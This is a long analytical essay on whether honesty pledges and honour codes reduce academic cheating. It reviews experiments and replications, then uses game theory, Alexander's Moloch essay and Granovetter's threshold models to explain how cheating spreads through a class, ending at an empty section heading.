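Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke (2019), in *Content Matters*, write the decision as a formula. In words, a person cheats if

*gain − expected penalty − cost to conscience + pull of defiance > 0*

Defiance, which psychologists call reactance, is the urge to do something because someone has tried to stop you. The formula includes it only when someone has asked for a promise, so a pledge can make people either more or less honest.

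Suppose three students would each gain 5 from cheating and expect a penalty of 1, but would feel guilt of 1, 3 and 8 on the same scale. Without a pledge, the first two cheat and the third doesn't. A pledge that adds 2 to each student's guilt stops only the second, because the first still gains more than he loses and the third was never going to cheat. If being asked to sign also annoys the second student so much that defiance adds more than 1 to the appeal of cheating, he cheats after all. A pledge can only change the behaviour of people whose gains and losses from cheating are nearly equal, so its effect depends on how many of them there are.

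Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues cite a review of 63 experiments, which found that some people seem to cheat in any circumstances and some never do, while the rest respond to such things as monitoring and how bad lying makes them feel. This may be why an appeal to honour reduced theft from a newspaper box in one field experiment, but in another failed to make people who were already evading the television licence fee pay it.

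### The experiments that made pledges famous

Mazar, Amir and Ariely gave people five minutes to work on problems and paid them for each correct answer. The researchers marked some participants' work and let others mark their own. Those who marked their own claimed higher scores, presumably because some cheated. But they claimed lower scores if they had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments, or had signed a statement that the study fell under the university's honour system.

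In 2018 Bruno Verschuere and colleagues published an attempt by many laboratories to repeat the Ten Commandments experiment, with 4,674 participants. They found no sign that recalling the commandments made people more honest. They did not repeat the honour-system version, which is closer to what colleges do, so their result doesn't directly refute it. But both experiments came from the same paper and used much the same method, so it would be unwise to rely much on the honour-system result, which nobody retested.

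In a 2012 paper, Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Max Bazerman and Ariely reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top, before giving any information, than if they sign at the bottom. In 2020 all five researchers, with two colleagues, reported that the result did not replicate. In 2021 Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson published evidence that someone had fabricated data in the paper's field experiment, which used insurance forms, and the journal retracted the paper. Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues (2024) recount these events in *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments*.

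The retraction removes the best-known argument for moving a signature to the top of the page. It has less bearing on whether a signature helps at all, because everyone in the comparison signed somewhere on the page. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #24*, a review of later tests, studies have found differences between signing first and not signing, but not between signing first and signing last.

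### A promise against a threat

Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues tested an honour code on students who had something to gain by cheating. Microsoft Research India offered engineering students a free online course in algorithms, with a certificate for passing the final exam and an internship interview for the top scorers. Some students saw no extra message at the online exam. Others had to type out either an honour code promising not to visit other websites or a warning listing three consequences of cheating, such as losing their course account.

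The researchers looked for written answers that matched a website or another student's answer. They also set a trap by posting the exam questions on their own site, which came up first in a search and had a button marked "Click to show answer" that produced a fake time-out. Students who visited the site on a phone could escape detection, so the true rates of cheating were probably higher than the measured rates.

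In August 2014, 34% of students with no message cheated, compared with 25% of those who typed the honour code and 15% of those who typed the warning. When the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2015 with about half as many students, those who typed the warning again cheated about half as often as those with no message (13% against 26%), but this time the difference was not statistically significant. The honour code had no detectable effect in February, and its nine-point advantage in August was not significant either. With only about 130 students in each group, however, a real effect of that size could easily have failed to reach significance, so the August result is uncertain and does not show that honour codes do nothing.

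They then ran a similar test on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. More than 2,000 workers in India and the United States answered questions about a website they had been told not to visit. Workers who got every answer right earned a one-dollar bonus. The warning cut cheating from 42% to 18% in India and from 19% to 10% in the United States. In both countries, cheating was slightly lower with the honour code than with no message, but neither difference was significant.

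Typing the honour code reduced confessions more than it reduced cheating. At the end of the task, the researchers asked workers whether they had visited the forbidden site. In India, 38% of the cheaters who had seen no message admitted it, but only 10.5% of those who had typed the honour code did. In the United States, admissions fell from about 20% to 7%, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

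This weakens the survey evidence on honour codes. Concealment could explain the whole gap in reported cheating if cheaters at code colleges were half as likely to confess as cheaters elsewhere. In this experiment, cheaters who had promised not to cheat were only about a third as likely to confess as those who had made no promise. Concealment on that scale is clearly possible, although these workers had made their promise minutes before and may have feared losing their pay, whereas students answer surveys anonymously and long after the exam.

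### Reminders in Chinese classrooms

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2023) found much larger effects among university students in China who took unsupervised exams. They detected cheating by including questions that students could not answer correctly without it. They also shuffled several versions of the quiz booklet, so that students in the same room received different messages.

EdCentral, a site that summarises education research, gives the results of both studies. In the first, 54% of the 82 students who got no reminder cheated. Among the 85 who read a description of the honesty policy, with no mention of penalties, 32% cheated. Among the 93 who read about two real students who had cheated and been punished with a mark on their record or the loss of a degree, 23% cheated.

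In the second study every booklet described the penalties, and each of the four groups had about 128 students.

| Message in the booklet | Students who cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 26.6 |
| Penalties, and a statement that this was a "trust exam" | 24.0 |
| Penalties, trust exam and honesty policy | 17.1 |
| Penalties, trust exam and real cases | 15.6 |

The drop from 54% to 32% is too large to put down to chance, and the message that produced it contained no threat. The smaller differences between the reminders could be chance in groups of this size. Telling students that they were trusted seems to have made little difference, although supporters of honour codes expect students to repay trust with honesty. A line in a booklet, however, may have done little to make students feel trusted.

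These students read a message but did not sign a pledge, so the results are more direct evidence for reminders than for pledges. Reminders helped less in a separate trial with supervised exams, where cheating fell from 68% to 55%, according to the University of Toronto's education institute, OISE (2023).

Another Chinese experiment, reported in *Can Priming Legal Consequences and the Concept of Honesty Decrease Cheating*, found no benefit. Researchers filmed freshmen's final exams with hidden cameras. Some classes first read a handout about honesty, and others read one about the legal consequences of cheating. Neither group cheated less than classes that had received only an attendance form. Final exams matter more than a midterm quiz, so a handout may not have outweighed the gain from cheating. The researchers also had to spot cheating on film, which is harder than marking an impossible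 question.

### When signing made copying worse

In *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams*, Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke (2024) report that they asked some German undergraduates, before a real exam, to sign a declaration that they would not use forbidden materials or give or receive forbidden help. Those who signed copied about twice as much as those who did not.

They measured copying from the answers. Two students who sit together will give many of the same multiple-choice answers even if neither looks up, because they attended the same lectures and made the same mistakes. So the researchers compared the answers of real neighbours with those of pairs who had not sat together. If real neighbours agree more often than such pairs, the excess is a sign of copying:

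*copying = agreement between real neighbours − agreement between students sitting apart*

This method detects copying across a whole room without relying on confessions, but it can miss cheating that uses phones, hidden notes or answers whispered from beyond the next seat. The declaration may therefore have affected other kinds of cheating differently.

An earlier version of the research, *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?* (Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky, 2019), traces the increase in cheating to students of below-average ability and offers two explanations. Students may have cheated out of defiance, or asking for a promise may have weakened the norm of honesty. A student who had assumed that hardly anybody cheats may wonder why the university suddenly needs everyone to sign, and conclude that cheating is common.

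The second explanation seems more likely to me in a setting like this, because the students' expectations of each other's honesty started high and so could fall further.

Other tests in real courses rely on rougher measures. In *Do academic honesty statements work?*, Alm, Button and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned honesty statements in college exams and found no significant difference in scores. They used scores as a stand-in for cheating, which works only if cheating raises scores. It didn't in the Indian algorithms exam, where cheaters averaged 30% and honest students 40%. Two students there submitted a passage about cowbirds from an ornithology journal, the top search result for a phrase in the question. A statement could therefore reduce cheating without changing the average score.

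Ariail, Khayati and Hulsey (2025), in *The Effect of An Integrity Statement on Exam Cheating by Accounting Students*, studied 8,465 online exams and found that monitoring software flagged less suspicious behaviour when the exam opened with a statement that named the penalties for cheating. But they don't describe assigning the statement at random, and the software also flags innocent events, such as a noisy dog interrupting one student.

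### The same declaration, tested twice

Before their null result of 2024, Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke ran a smaller laboratory experiment that seemed to explain why pledges sometimes backfire. Each of 303 participants drew a number from one to six on a computer and reported it. They earned €5 for reporting a five and nothing for reporting any other number. The computer recorded the draws, so the researchers knew who had lied. Some participants had first signed one of three declarations.

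In *Content Matters*, 28% of people who signed nothing lied when they had the chance, compared with 12% of those who first acknowledged "the principles of ethically sound behavior". A neutral promise to follow the rules made no significant difference, but when the same promise came with a threat of exclusion from future experiments, 47% lied. The increase came from people who had scored high on a questionnaire about defiance. These results seemed to show that colleges should appeal to ethics and leave out threats.

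After referees raised concerns about the size and design of the first test, the researchers joined Simeon Schudy to run a larger one, with a plan registered in advance. They used the same ethical and threatening declarations in two laboratories and online. Of the 691 people who could gain by lying, 32.5% of those who signed nothing lied, compared with 31.1% of those who signed the ethical declaration and 31.3% of those who signed the threatening one. Cagala and colleagues also found that defiant people reacted no differently from others.

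The second result deserves more weight. Each group in the first experiment had only about 60 people who could gain by lying, and groups that small can differ widely by chance. The second experiment was precise enough to rule out effects as large as those in the first, but not a drop of a few percentage points.

### Twenty-one oaths

Detecting an effect of a few points takes a very large experiment. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. The researchers included Mazar and Ariely, as well as Glogowsky and Schudy, who had found no effect. Participants earned money from a sorting task, declared their income and paid 35% tax on the amount they declared. They could lie without risk of punishment.

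Ten of the 21 oaths raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no significant effect. The average increase across all the oaths was 3.9 points, according to the business school IESE. The most effective oath, which had people declare that they would honestly report their final income from the sorting task, nearly halved evasion. The experts who had helped choose the oaths could not predict which would work best.

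Young (2025), in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*, describes the oaths that failed, which included general statements such as "I am an honest person" and "Honesty fosters trust in society", and oaths that stressed guilt or the damage that lying would do to a person's self-image. These failures are a problem for a simple reading of Mazar, Amir and Ariely's theory, under which reminding people of their self-image should help. The researchers keep part of the theory in their explanation. They think a specific oath leaves less room for excuses, while someone who has promised only to be a good person can still decide that a small lie doesn't count.

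Earlier research also points to a small average benefit. In *Committed Dishonesty*, Zickfeld, Karg and colleagues combined experiments on social commitment and found that oaths and pledges increased honesty by 0.27 standard deviations, though there was some sign that journals had favoured positive results. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a later series of studies in which the effect was about half as large, at 0.13 standard deviations. In one of those studies, the oath increased dishonesty.

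### Why the results differ

Wording explains some of the disagreement. But Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues' honour code was specific and still had no clear effect, so specific wording alone isn't enough. Princeton's pledge is closer to the general kind. It names no particular act, so it rules something out only if students know what the code forbids. It is also in the past tense, so it can deter cheating only if students think about it before they finish the exam.

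A message about penalties can work by changing what people expect to happen to them, without affecting their conscience, and the warning in India probably worked this way. But people have to believe the message. In *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, Dench and Joyce found that telling students that their teachers could detect plagiarism had little effect. Telling students that they had been caught and were now on a watch list cut later attempts by at least 65%. The threat of exclusion in the German laboratory was vaguer, and participants had also read that their pay depended only on the number they reported.

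Stakes also matter, but perhaps less than one might expect. The one-dollar bonus on Mechanical Turk was worth far more to workers in India, whose average income was about a seventh of the Americans', and they cheated more than twice as often as the Americans did. The warning still cut cheating by about half in both countries. Nobody has varied the stakes in a real exam while holding the pledge constant, so it is unclear whether a pledge that works when a few dollars are at stake would also work when a degree is.

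Defiance has less support as a general explanation, since the larger German experiment found no sign of it. The idea that a pledge changes beliefs about other people has been tested less, but it would explain why signing did harm in a real exam, where students care what their classmates are doing, and made no difference in a laboratory, where each person reported a number alone.

### From one signature to a whole honour system

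A rough calculation suggests that a pledge alone could not produce the whole gap between colleges with and without codes. The rate of serious exam cheating that McCabe and Pavela gave for colleges without a code was 45%, compared with 23% at colleges with traditional codes. An effect of 0.13 standard deviations would lower the 45% to about 39%, and an effect of 0.27 would lower it to about 33%. If codes really cause the gap, the pledge might account for between a quarter and a half of it, and other parts of the system for the rest. This is only a guide, because it applies results from small games to exams.

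The experiments also leave out most of what might make a pledge matter at a college with a code. Zhao and colleagues shuffled their booklets, so students did not know what their neighbours had read. Under an honour code, everybody knows that everybody signs, which could reassure students that their classmates are honest. A student may also write the same words on every exam for four years. The promise could become a habit or an empty formality, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show which. It also can't include a student court that treats a false pledge as a second offence.

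An honour code also asks for loyalty to a community, and loyalty can work against honesty. In *Committed Dishonesty*, feeling committed to other people or groups reduced participants' honesty by 0.22 standard deviations, nearly as much as oaths increased it. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, offering business students a truth-telling oath cut dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, a borderline result, but the oath worked much better against lies that hurt the other person than against lies that benefited both. Letting a friend copy an answer is closer to a lie that benefits both. Yet in the 1999 survey, students at code colleges were only about half as likely as others to admit helping someone cheat on a test. If that difference is real, signing the code is unlikely to be the main reason for it.

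## Why would an honest student cheat because others do?

In most of the pledge experiments, one person's cheating left the other participants no worse off. In a college course, it can lower classmates' grades and make their degrees worth less. An honest student who thinks others are cheating therefore expects to do worse than she would in an honest class. This gives her a grievance, but she has a reason to cheat only if the gain would outweigh the guilt and risk, and the guilt may shrink when she believes that everyone else is cheating.

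### What a cheater takes from classmates

An instructor who grades on a curve awards grades by rank instead of by a fixed standard. Suppose the best twelve papers in a class of sixty get an A, and an honest student would have come twelfth. If a classmate who would have come twentieth looks up answers on his phone and finishes fifth, the honest student drops to thirteenth and gets a B, although her paper is just as good. If an A had required 90 marks out of 100 instead, his cheating could still have got him an A he didn't deserve, but it wouldn't have changed her grade.

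When grades depend on rank, students just above a grade boundary have the most to fear from classmates' cheating, while the best student in the class can probably ignore it. If everybody cheats to the same extent, the ranking goes back to roughly what it was, but the class has learned less.

Cheating also harms honest students under a fixed standard, because employers treat grades as evidence of ability. Suppose 20 students earn an A and five others get one by cheating. One A in five is now false, and an employer who can't tell which will trust all 25 a little less. Only the cheater benefits from a false A, but everyone who holds the grade shares the loss of trust.

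Howell (2009), in *The Moral and Organizational Implications of Cheating in College*, doubts that this damage always occurs. He imagines an engineering student who writes formulas on the brim of her cap because her university makes students memorise them, while another university provides them in the exam. If her classmates forget the formulas within a week, her grade doesn't mislead an employer about what she can do. On his view, cheating deceives employers and free-rides on the college's reputation only when the exam tests something worthwhile. He is probably right about employers, but if the exam is graded on a curve, her cheating can still lower an honest classmate's grade, even if the formulas are pointless.

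### Two students and one exam

Two students each decide whether to cheat without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are what one of them gets, on an arbitrary scale that covers her grade, what she learns and what her degree will be worth. They exclude guilt and punishment for now.

| Her choice | The other is honest | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat | 4 | 1 |

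She gains 1 by cheating whatever the other student does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other is honest and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. The other student faces the same choice, so both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did.

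If she stays honest, the other student's cheating takes her from 3 to 0, but her gain from cheating is still exactly 1. If only these numbers matter to her, she is an unconditional cheater who would have cheated in an honest class too, so nobody has corrupted her.

Most students don't seem to be like this. In the Indian algorithms exam, the researchers caught only about a third of the students who had seen no message. Some others cheated without being caught, but many of the rest presumably held back out of conscience. Suppose our student feels guilt of 2 if she cheats while the other student is honest, but only 0.5 if the other student is cheating too.

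| Her choice, counting guilt | The other is honest | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 3 | 0 |
| Cheat | 2 | 0.5 |

Now her best choice depends on the other student. If he is honest, she gets 3 by being honest and 2 by cheating. If he cheats, she gets nothing by being honest and 0.5 by cheating. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if others cooperate and defecting is best if they do not. In one equilibrium both students are honest and get 3 each, and in the other both cheat and get 0.5 each. Both would prefer the honest outcome, but when both are cheating, neither can gain by turning honest alone. A student with these payoffs is a conditional cheater, who cheats only when she believes enough others do.

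The result depends on the drop in guilt. If her guilt were 2 in both cases, she would be honest whatever the other did, and if it were 0.5 in both, she would always cheat. Guilt plausibly falls when others cheat, because a student who cheats among honest classmates is taking something from them, but among cheaters she can tell herself that she is only getting her own place back. If people cheat as far as they can excuse it, as Mazar, Amir and Ariely proposed, "everyone does it" is a convenient excuse. But the guilt figures are invented, and some students would feel just as guilty among cheaters.

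She usually has to guess what the other student is doing. If she puts the chance that he is cheating at *p*, she can expect:

*from honesty: 3 × (1 − p)*

*from cheating: 2 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p*

The two are equal when *p* is two-thirds. She stays honest if she thinks *p* is lower and cheats if she thinks it is higher. A student who felt guilt of only 1.2 towards an honest classmate would cheat once she thought *p* was above about 29%. So two students who would both be honest in an honest class can react differently to the same rumour.

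### Where an honour code enters the payoffs

If anyone who cheats also faces an expected penalty of more than 0.5, cheating has a negative payoff even when the other student cheats, so honesty is the better choice and the dishonest equilibrium disappears. A smaller penalty also helps, because the student needs to be more suspicious before she cheats. With an expected penalty of 0.2, she stays honest until she thinks there is an 80% chance that the other is cheating. A student who feels no guilt needs an expected penalty of more than 1 to stay honest.

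Even 0.5 may be hard to reach. At Middlebury, 97% of the students who admitted breaking the honour code had not been caught. If a cheater has a 3% chance of being punished, the punishment has to lower her payoff by more than 16.7 on this scale, over five times what she gets from an honest exam. A year's suspension might be that bad for her, but a letter of apology wouldn't be.

The parts of an honour code act on different numbers in the example.

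| Part of the code | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Signed pledge | Raises guilt |
| Unsupervised exams | Raise guilt if students value the trust, but lower the chance of being caught |
| Duty to report | Raises the expected penalty if students comply |
| Student court and its penalties | Raise the expected penalty |
| Instructors' promise not to set tempting work | Lowers the gain from cheating |
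| Everyone knowing that everyone has signed | Lowers the believed chance that others cheat |

McCabe's 1999 survey suggests that guilt matters more than the penalty, since students at code colleges took copying more seriously but did not expect more cheaters to be caught. But a pledge may increase cheating by making students suspect their classmates. If that is why the German students who signed a declaration copied more, the declaration raised *p* by enough to outweigh any guilt it added.

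### When reassurance is enough

In a prisoner's dilemma, a student who is convinced that her classmates are honest will still cheat and get her payoff of 4. Only a change in the payoffs will stop her, such as a more likely penalty or an exam on which cheating gains less. In an assurance game, a change in beliefs is enough. If both students come to believe that the other is honest, both will be honest, and their beliefs will prove correct. If they suspect each other of cheating, both will cheat, so a false rumour of widespread cheating can become true.

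*From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018), a study of shared resources, describes reform as a change in how people rank the possible outcomes. One change turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a further change turns the stag hunt into a game in which everyone's interests are fully aligned. In the exam, guilt made the first change, and a penalty above 0.5 would make the second.

Jeffrey Young (2020), in *No Honor Among Cheaters*, proposed breaking up cheating rings in online courses by offering a grade bonus to any member who secretly exposed the ring to the instructor. In his example, two students who keep sharing answers gain 7 percentage points each. If one betrays the other, the betrayer gains 5 and the other loses 10. If each betrays the other, both gain 1. Young calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but it is an assurance game in which the students cooperate by cheating, because a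 student who expects her partner to keep quiet gains 7 by keeping quiet too and only 5 by betraying him.

Young assumes that each student thinks the other is equally likely to betray or stay loyal. Betrayal is then worth 3 on average (he gives 3.5, an arithmetic error) and loyalty −1.5. With his payoffs, however, loyalty becomes the better choice once a student is more than about 85% sure that her partner will stay loyal, and friends who have shared answers all term may well be that sure. Only a few of his students seemed interested in the bonus in spring 2020, and they lost interest when the pandemic brought in pass-fail grading. A bonus of more than 7 would make the game a real prisoner's dilemma, in which betrayal is the better choice however much the students trust each other.

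### Alexander's Moloch

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how competition can drive people to give up something they all value. One person gets ahead by sacrificing it, and his rivals have to do the same or lose. Once they all have, nobody is ahead any more and the thing they valued is gone. Cheating can spread this way in a class graded on a curve, until the ranking is the same as before but the students learn less.

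One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of a piece he wrote about five years earlier, describes it more fully. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. Then a farmer called Steve switches his filter off and earns $999 while the others earn $699, so they begin to switch theirs off too. Once 400 filters are off, Steve earns $600 and the farmers still running filters earn $300. The farmers agree on a pact to run filters, but one refuses to join, and the pact collapses in the same way.

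The farmers face a prisoner's dilemma. A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he gains $299 however many others have already switched theirs off. Steve may have given his neighbours the idea, but he didn't change what they stood to gain. If students' incentives were like this, a few visible cheaters would only make the others start cheating sooner than they would have anyway.

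Another of Alexander's examples is a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks, criticises or fails to enforce either rule. Every citizen hates this, but each obeys because he expects the others to kill him if he doesn't. If people stopped expecting enforcement, nobody would have any reason to continue the shocks. On the lake, by contrast, farmers would still want to switch off their filters even if they all expected clean water.

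Alexander thinks coordination is the best protection against both kinds of trap. It requires an agreement and a way to enforce it, such as a ruler who punishes anyone on the lake without a filter. He also applies this idea to cheating, where a school can punish students who break its rules, but students also enforce a rule when they shun and distrust cheaters. An honour code is an attempt to make formal use of this enforcement by students.

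He adds that the people who run such institutions have incentives of their own. Howell gives the example of professors, who could set assignments in documented stages. This would let them follow a student's thinking and make it almost impossible to hand in bought or copied work. But it takes a great deal of time, promotion committees don't reward it, and administrators have little reason to require it. So a professor who would like an honest class may keep setting work that is easy to cheat on.

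### Bad equilibria and better ones

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, draws a distinction that Alexander's essay blurs. He isn't surprised when people fail to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if nothing enforces cooperation, but he is frustrated when a group stays in a bad equilibrium although a better one would be just as stable. His example is the classified advertising website Craigslist. Its users might all prefer a better site, but the first seller to move would find no buyers there, and the first buyer would find no sellers.

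Yudkowsky argues that people can change their behaviour together only if they trust whoever calls for the change and know that others do too. So it may not be enough for a professor to tell each student privately that most of the class is honest. A student who believes the professor may still suspect that her classmates don't, and that they will cheat to protect themselves. A public announcement is more likely to work, because each student can see that the others have heard it.

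Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, replied to Alexander in *Moloch Hasn't Won*. He goes through Alexander's fourteen examples and points out that people mostly resist these traps. For instance, communities usually get most of their members to contribute, and players in repeated prisoner's dilemmas often cooperate. He thinks pessimists wrongly assume nearly perfect competition, in which anyone who passes up an advantage is driven out. Few students face such competition. Someone who gets a B instead of an A usually still graduates, and even at colleges without honour codes, more than half of students did not admit to serious cheating in exams.

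*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* makes a related criticism, arguing that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish and that cooperation can win if they are only 95% selfish. If that means valuing another person's gain at 5% of one's own, 5% is too little in both examples here. A student with no other source of guilt would have to value her classmate's payoff at more than a third of her own before honesty became the better choice, and a fish farmer would have to value his neighbours' profits at about 30% of his own. Guilt about breaking a promise, or fear of what friends would think, could make up the difference.

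In a 2025 essay about students who use AI for their coursework, Mowshowitz is much less hopeful about cheating, but he puts little of the blame on competition between students. He argues that they cheat because they want the grade and see no value in the work, and he quotes a Columbia student who called most college assignments "not relevant". This argument is a more serious problem for the Moloch account than his earlier optimism. If students lose almost nothing they care about when everyone cheats, they aren't trapped. But they may be wrong about how much they lose. The journalist Megan McArdle, whom he also quotes, expects degrees earned with AI to lose their value once employers notice, which would hurt even a student who never cared about the essays.

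He also says that cheaters cheat out of habit, and cheat more and more until someone catches them. If so, having honest classmates would not make them honest again. But his main example is players of the card game Magic: The Gathering, whereas in the study that Vandehey and colleagues cite, most students who cheated did so only occasionally.

Colin Fraser, quoted in the essay, accuses the founder of a cheating app of wanting students to think that everybody else cheats and that they will fall behind if they don't. That message would be pointless in a prisoner's dilemma, where students would gain by cheating whatever they believed, but it could work very well on conditional cheaters.

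### Does "Moloch" describe an exam room?

The main objection to the label "Moloch" is that it covers two problems with different solutions. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the problems in *Meditations on Moloch* are mostly stag hunts. It notes that people usually meet again, have reputations and can make enforceable agreements, any of which can make cooperation stable. Readers who think only of a one-off prisoner's dilemma come to see Moloch as an unavoidable force, when often the group is stuck in a pattern it could change.

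The exam example shows this, using the payoffs without guilt. Two students sit many exams together, and each plans to be honest until the other cheats, then cheat in every exam after that. A student who cheats first gets 4 once and 1 in every later exam, compared with 3 each time for staying honest. Honesty is the better choice as long as there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another exam. But this works only if the students notice each other's cheating. In a class of sixty they often won't, and a student who retaliates by cheating also harms everyone who was honest.

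*Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* argues that Alexander never makes clear what Moloch is, and proposes a model from evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread through a population. The model fits Alexander's examples of rivals who must adapt or die out. It fits students less well, except perhaps in courses that decide who gets into medical school, where cheaters can take the places of honest applicants.

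Defenders of the broad label can reply that people in both games are stuck with an outcome they would reject if they could decide together. The AI Alignment Forum wiki entry *Moloch* defines the term roughly this way, as a bad equilibrium that no individual can leave alone. That is true of two students who both get 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and of two who both get 0.5 in the assurance game. The label therefore fairly describes what is wrong in a class where most people cheat reluctantly, but it doesn't help a dean decide whether to raise the penalty or to persuade students that their classmates are honest.

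In an assurance game, a bad equilibrium can be hard to escape even when a better one exists. A student who cheats gets at least 0.5 whatever the other student does, while one who is honest may get nothing, so cheating is the safe choice for anyone unsure of her classmates. Students may also want different kinds of honest community. Some would ban all help with homework and others only copying in exams, and Virginia's students argued for decades about a single penalty. The LessWrong essay compares this to two friends who want to spend the evening together but prefer different pubs, and who may each end up drinking alone if neither gives way.

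## How can a few cheaters change a whole community?

Cheating can spread from a few students to most of a class because each new cheater may give somebody else a reason to start. Some conditional cheaters need only hear a rumour of cheating, while others start only when nearly everybody else is cheating. These differences let a small group draw in a much larger one and determine whether the cheating stops when the small group leaves.

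### A hundred students and five cheaters

The standard account of this process is the sociologist Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, a person's threshold is the share of a group that must do something before that person does it too. His main example is a riot, but he also applies the idea to strikes, elections and people walking out of a boring lecture. A conditional cheater's threshold is the share of others she must believe are cheating before she starts.

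Take a class of 100 students with these thresholds:

| Number of students | When they cheat |
|---|---|
| 5 | Always |
| 10 | Once 5% of the class does |
| 20 | Once 15% does |
| 40 | Once 35% does |
| 25 | Never |

The class sits a series of exams, and after each one everybody learns how many people cheated. Only the five unconditional cheaters cheat in the first exam. They are 5% of the class, which is enough for ten more students to join them in the second exam, making 15. Twenty more join in the third, making 35, and another 40 in the fourth, making 75. The other 25 never cheat, so the number stays at 75.

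If a student who never cheats replaces one of the five unconditional cheaters, cheating stays at 4%, because everyone else's threshold is higher than that. A visitor would think the first class was dishonest and the second honest, although 99 of the 100 students are the same in both.

Granovetter makes this point with a crowd of 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with a single broken window. He imagines newspapers blaming "a crowd of radicals" for the first event and a lone troublemaker for the second. His rule for working out what happens next is:

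*share acting next time = share of people whose threshold is no higher than the share acting now*

Under the same rule, cheating can continue after the students who started it have left. Suppose the college expels all five unconditional cheaters and replaces them with students who never cheat. Seventy students are still cheating, and all of them continue because none needs more than 35% of the class to be cheating. These conditional cheaters now give each other enough reason to cheat without the five who started it.

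Without any unconditional cheaters, this class has four equilibria. It can settle with 0, 10, 30 or 70 students cheating, depending on how many cheat at the start. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes the possibility of several equilibria as the main finding of Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work on segregated neighbourhoods Granovetter had adapted. With the five unconditional cheaters present, the class has only one equilibrium, with 75 students cheating. Expelling the five would make an honest class possible again, but would not by itself produce one.

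Graduation may not end widespread cheating either. Suppose that a quarter of the 100 students leave each year, and that the newcomers have the same mix of thresholds but none of them cheats at first. After the first departures, about 52 students are still cheating, well above 35%, so newcomers with thresholds soon start too. The norm can outlast everyone who was there when it began. To bring cheating below 35%, the college would have to replace more than half the class at once. Real thresholds may change over the years, though, and the Stanford surveys suggest that a bad period can end.

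### Small differences between classes

Going from four cheaters to five matters so much only because the thresholds in the example fit together exactly. If nine students instead of ten had a threshold of 5%, cheating would stop at 14. Granovetter shows that the same sensitivity can appear with a more natural spread of thresholds. In his model of a riot, 100 people had thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds were bunched near the average, at most about six people rioted. Once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, nearly everyone did. The average threshold was the same, but enough people now had low thresholds to set off the rest.

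This makes it harder to compare colleges with and without honour codes. Two colleges whose students hold almost the same attitudes could have very different rates of cheating, and a survey of average attitudes wouldn't explain why. The number of colleges surveyed then matters even more, because a few where cheating happened to become the norm could account for much of a gap between the two groups.

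Chance also affects which students share a class. Suppose 5% of students at a large college are unconditional cheaters, and the college assigns students to classes of sixty at random. About 42% of those classes will have fewer than three unconditional cheaters, which is less than 5% of the class and too few to lead anyone with the thresholds above to cheat. Cheating could therefore spread through one section of a course while another section, with the same teacher and exam, stayed honest.

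Friendships matter too, if students pay more attention to friends than to strangers. Granovetter gives the example of a person in a crowd of 100 who will join a riot once 50% of the crowd has. If 48 people have joined, he would normally hold back. But if 15 of his 20 friends are among the 48 and he counts each friend twice, he sees 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Friendship can also stop a riot from spreading. When Granovetter's colleague simulated friendships in the crowd whose thresholds ran evenly from 0 to 99, the most common result was a single rioter instead of 100.

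People aren't perfectly consistent either. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome of a threshold model less sensitive to small differences between groups. The class with only four unconditional cheaters shows how this could happen. One day an honest student panics and cheats, which takes the total to five, and ten others start. She goes back to being honest, but the ten continue because 14% is still above their threshold. A second student's brief lapse takes the total from 14 to 15 and brings in 20 more, and a third takes it from 34 to 35 and brings in the last 40. The class now has nearly as many cheaters as the one that started with five. One cheater being honest for a day doesn't reverse this, since 73% is still far above everyone's threshold.

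Threshold models are better at explaining why a group might tip than at predicting when it will. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who studied the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her circumstances, then predicted what happened in the other five. His predictions were far better than those of simpler methods when the estimates explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. He also relied on some facts he could not have known in advance. Cheating would be harder to predict because students hide when they started doing it.

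### False beliefs can tip an honest class

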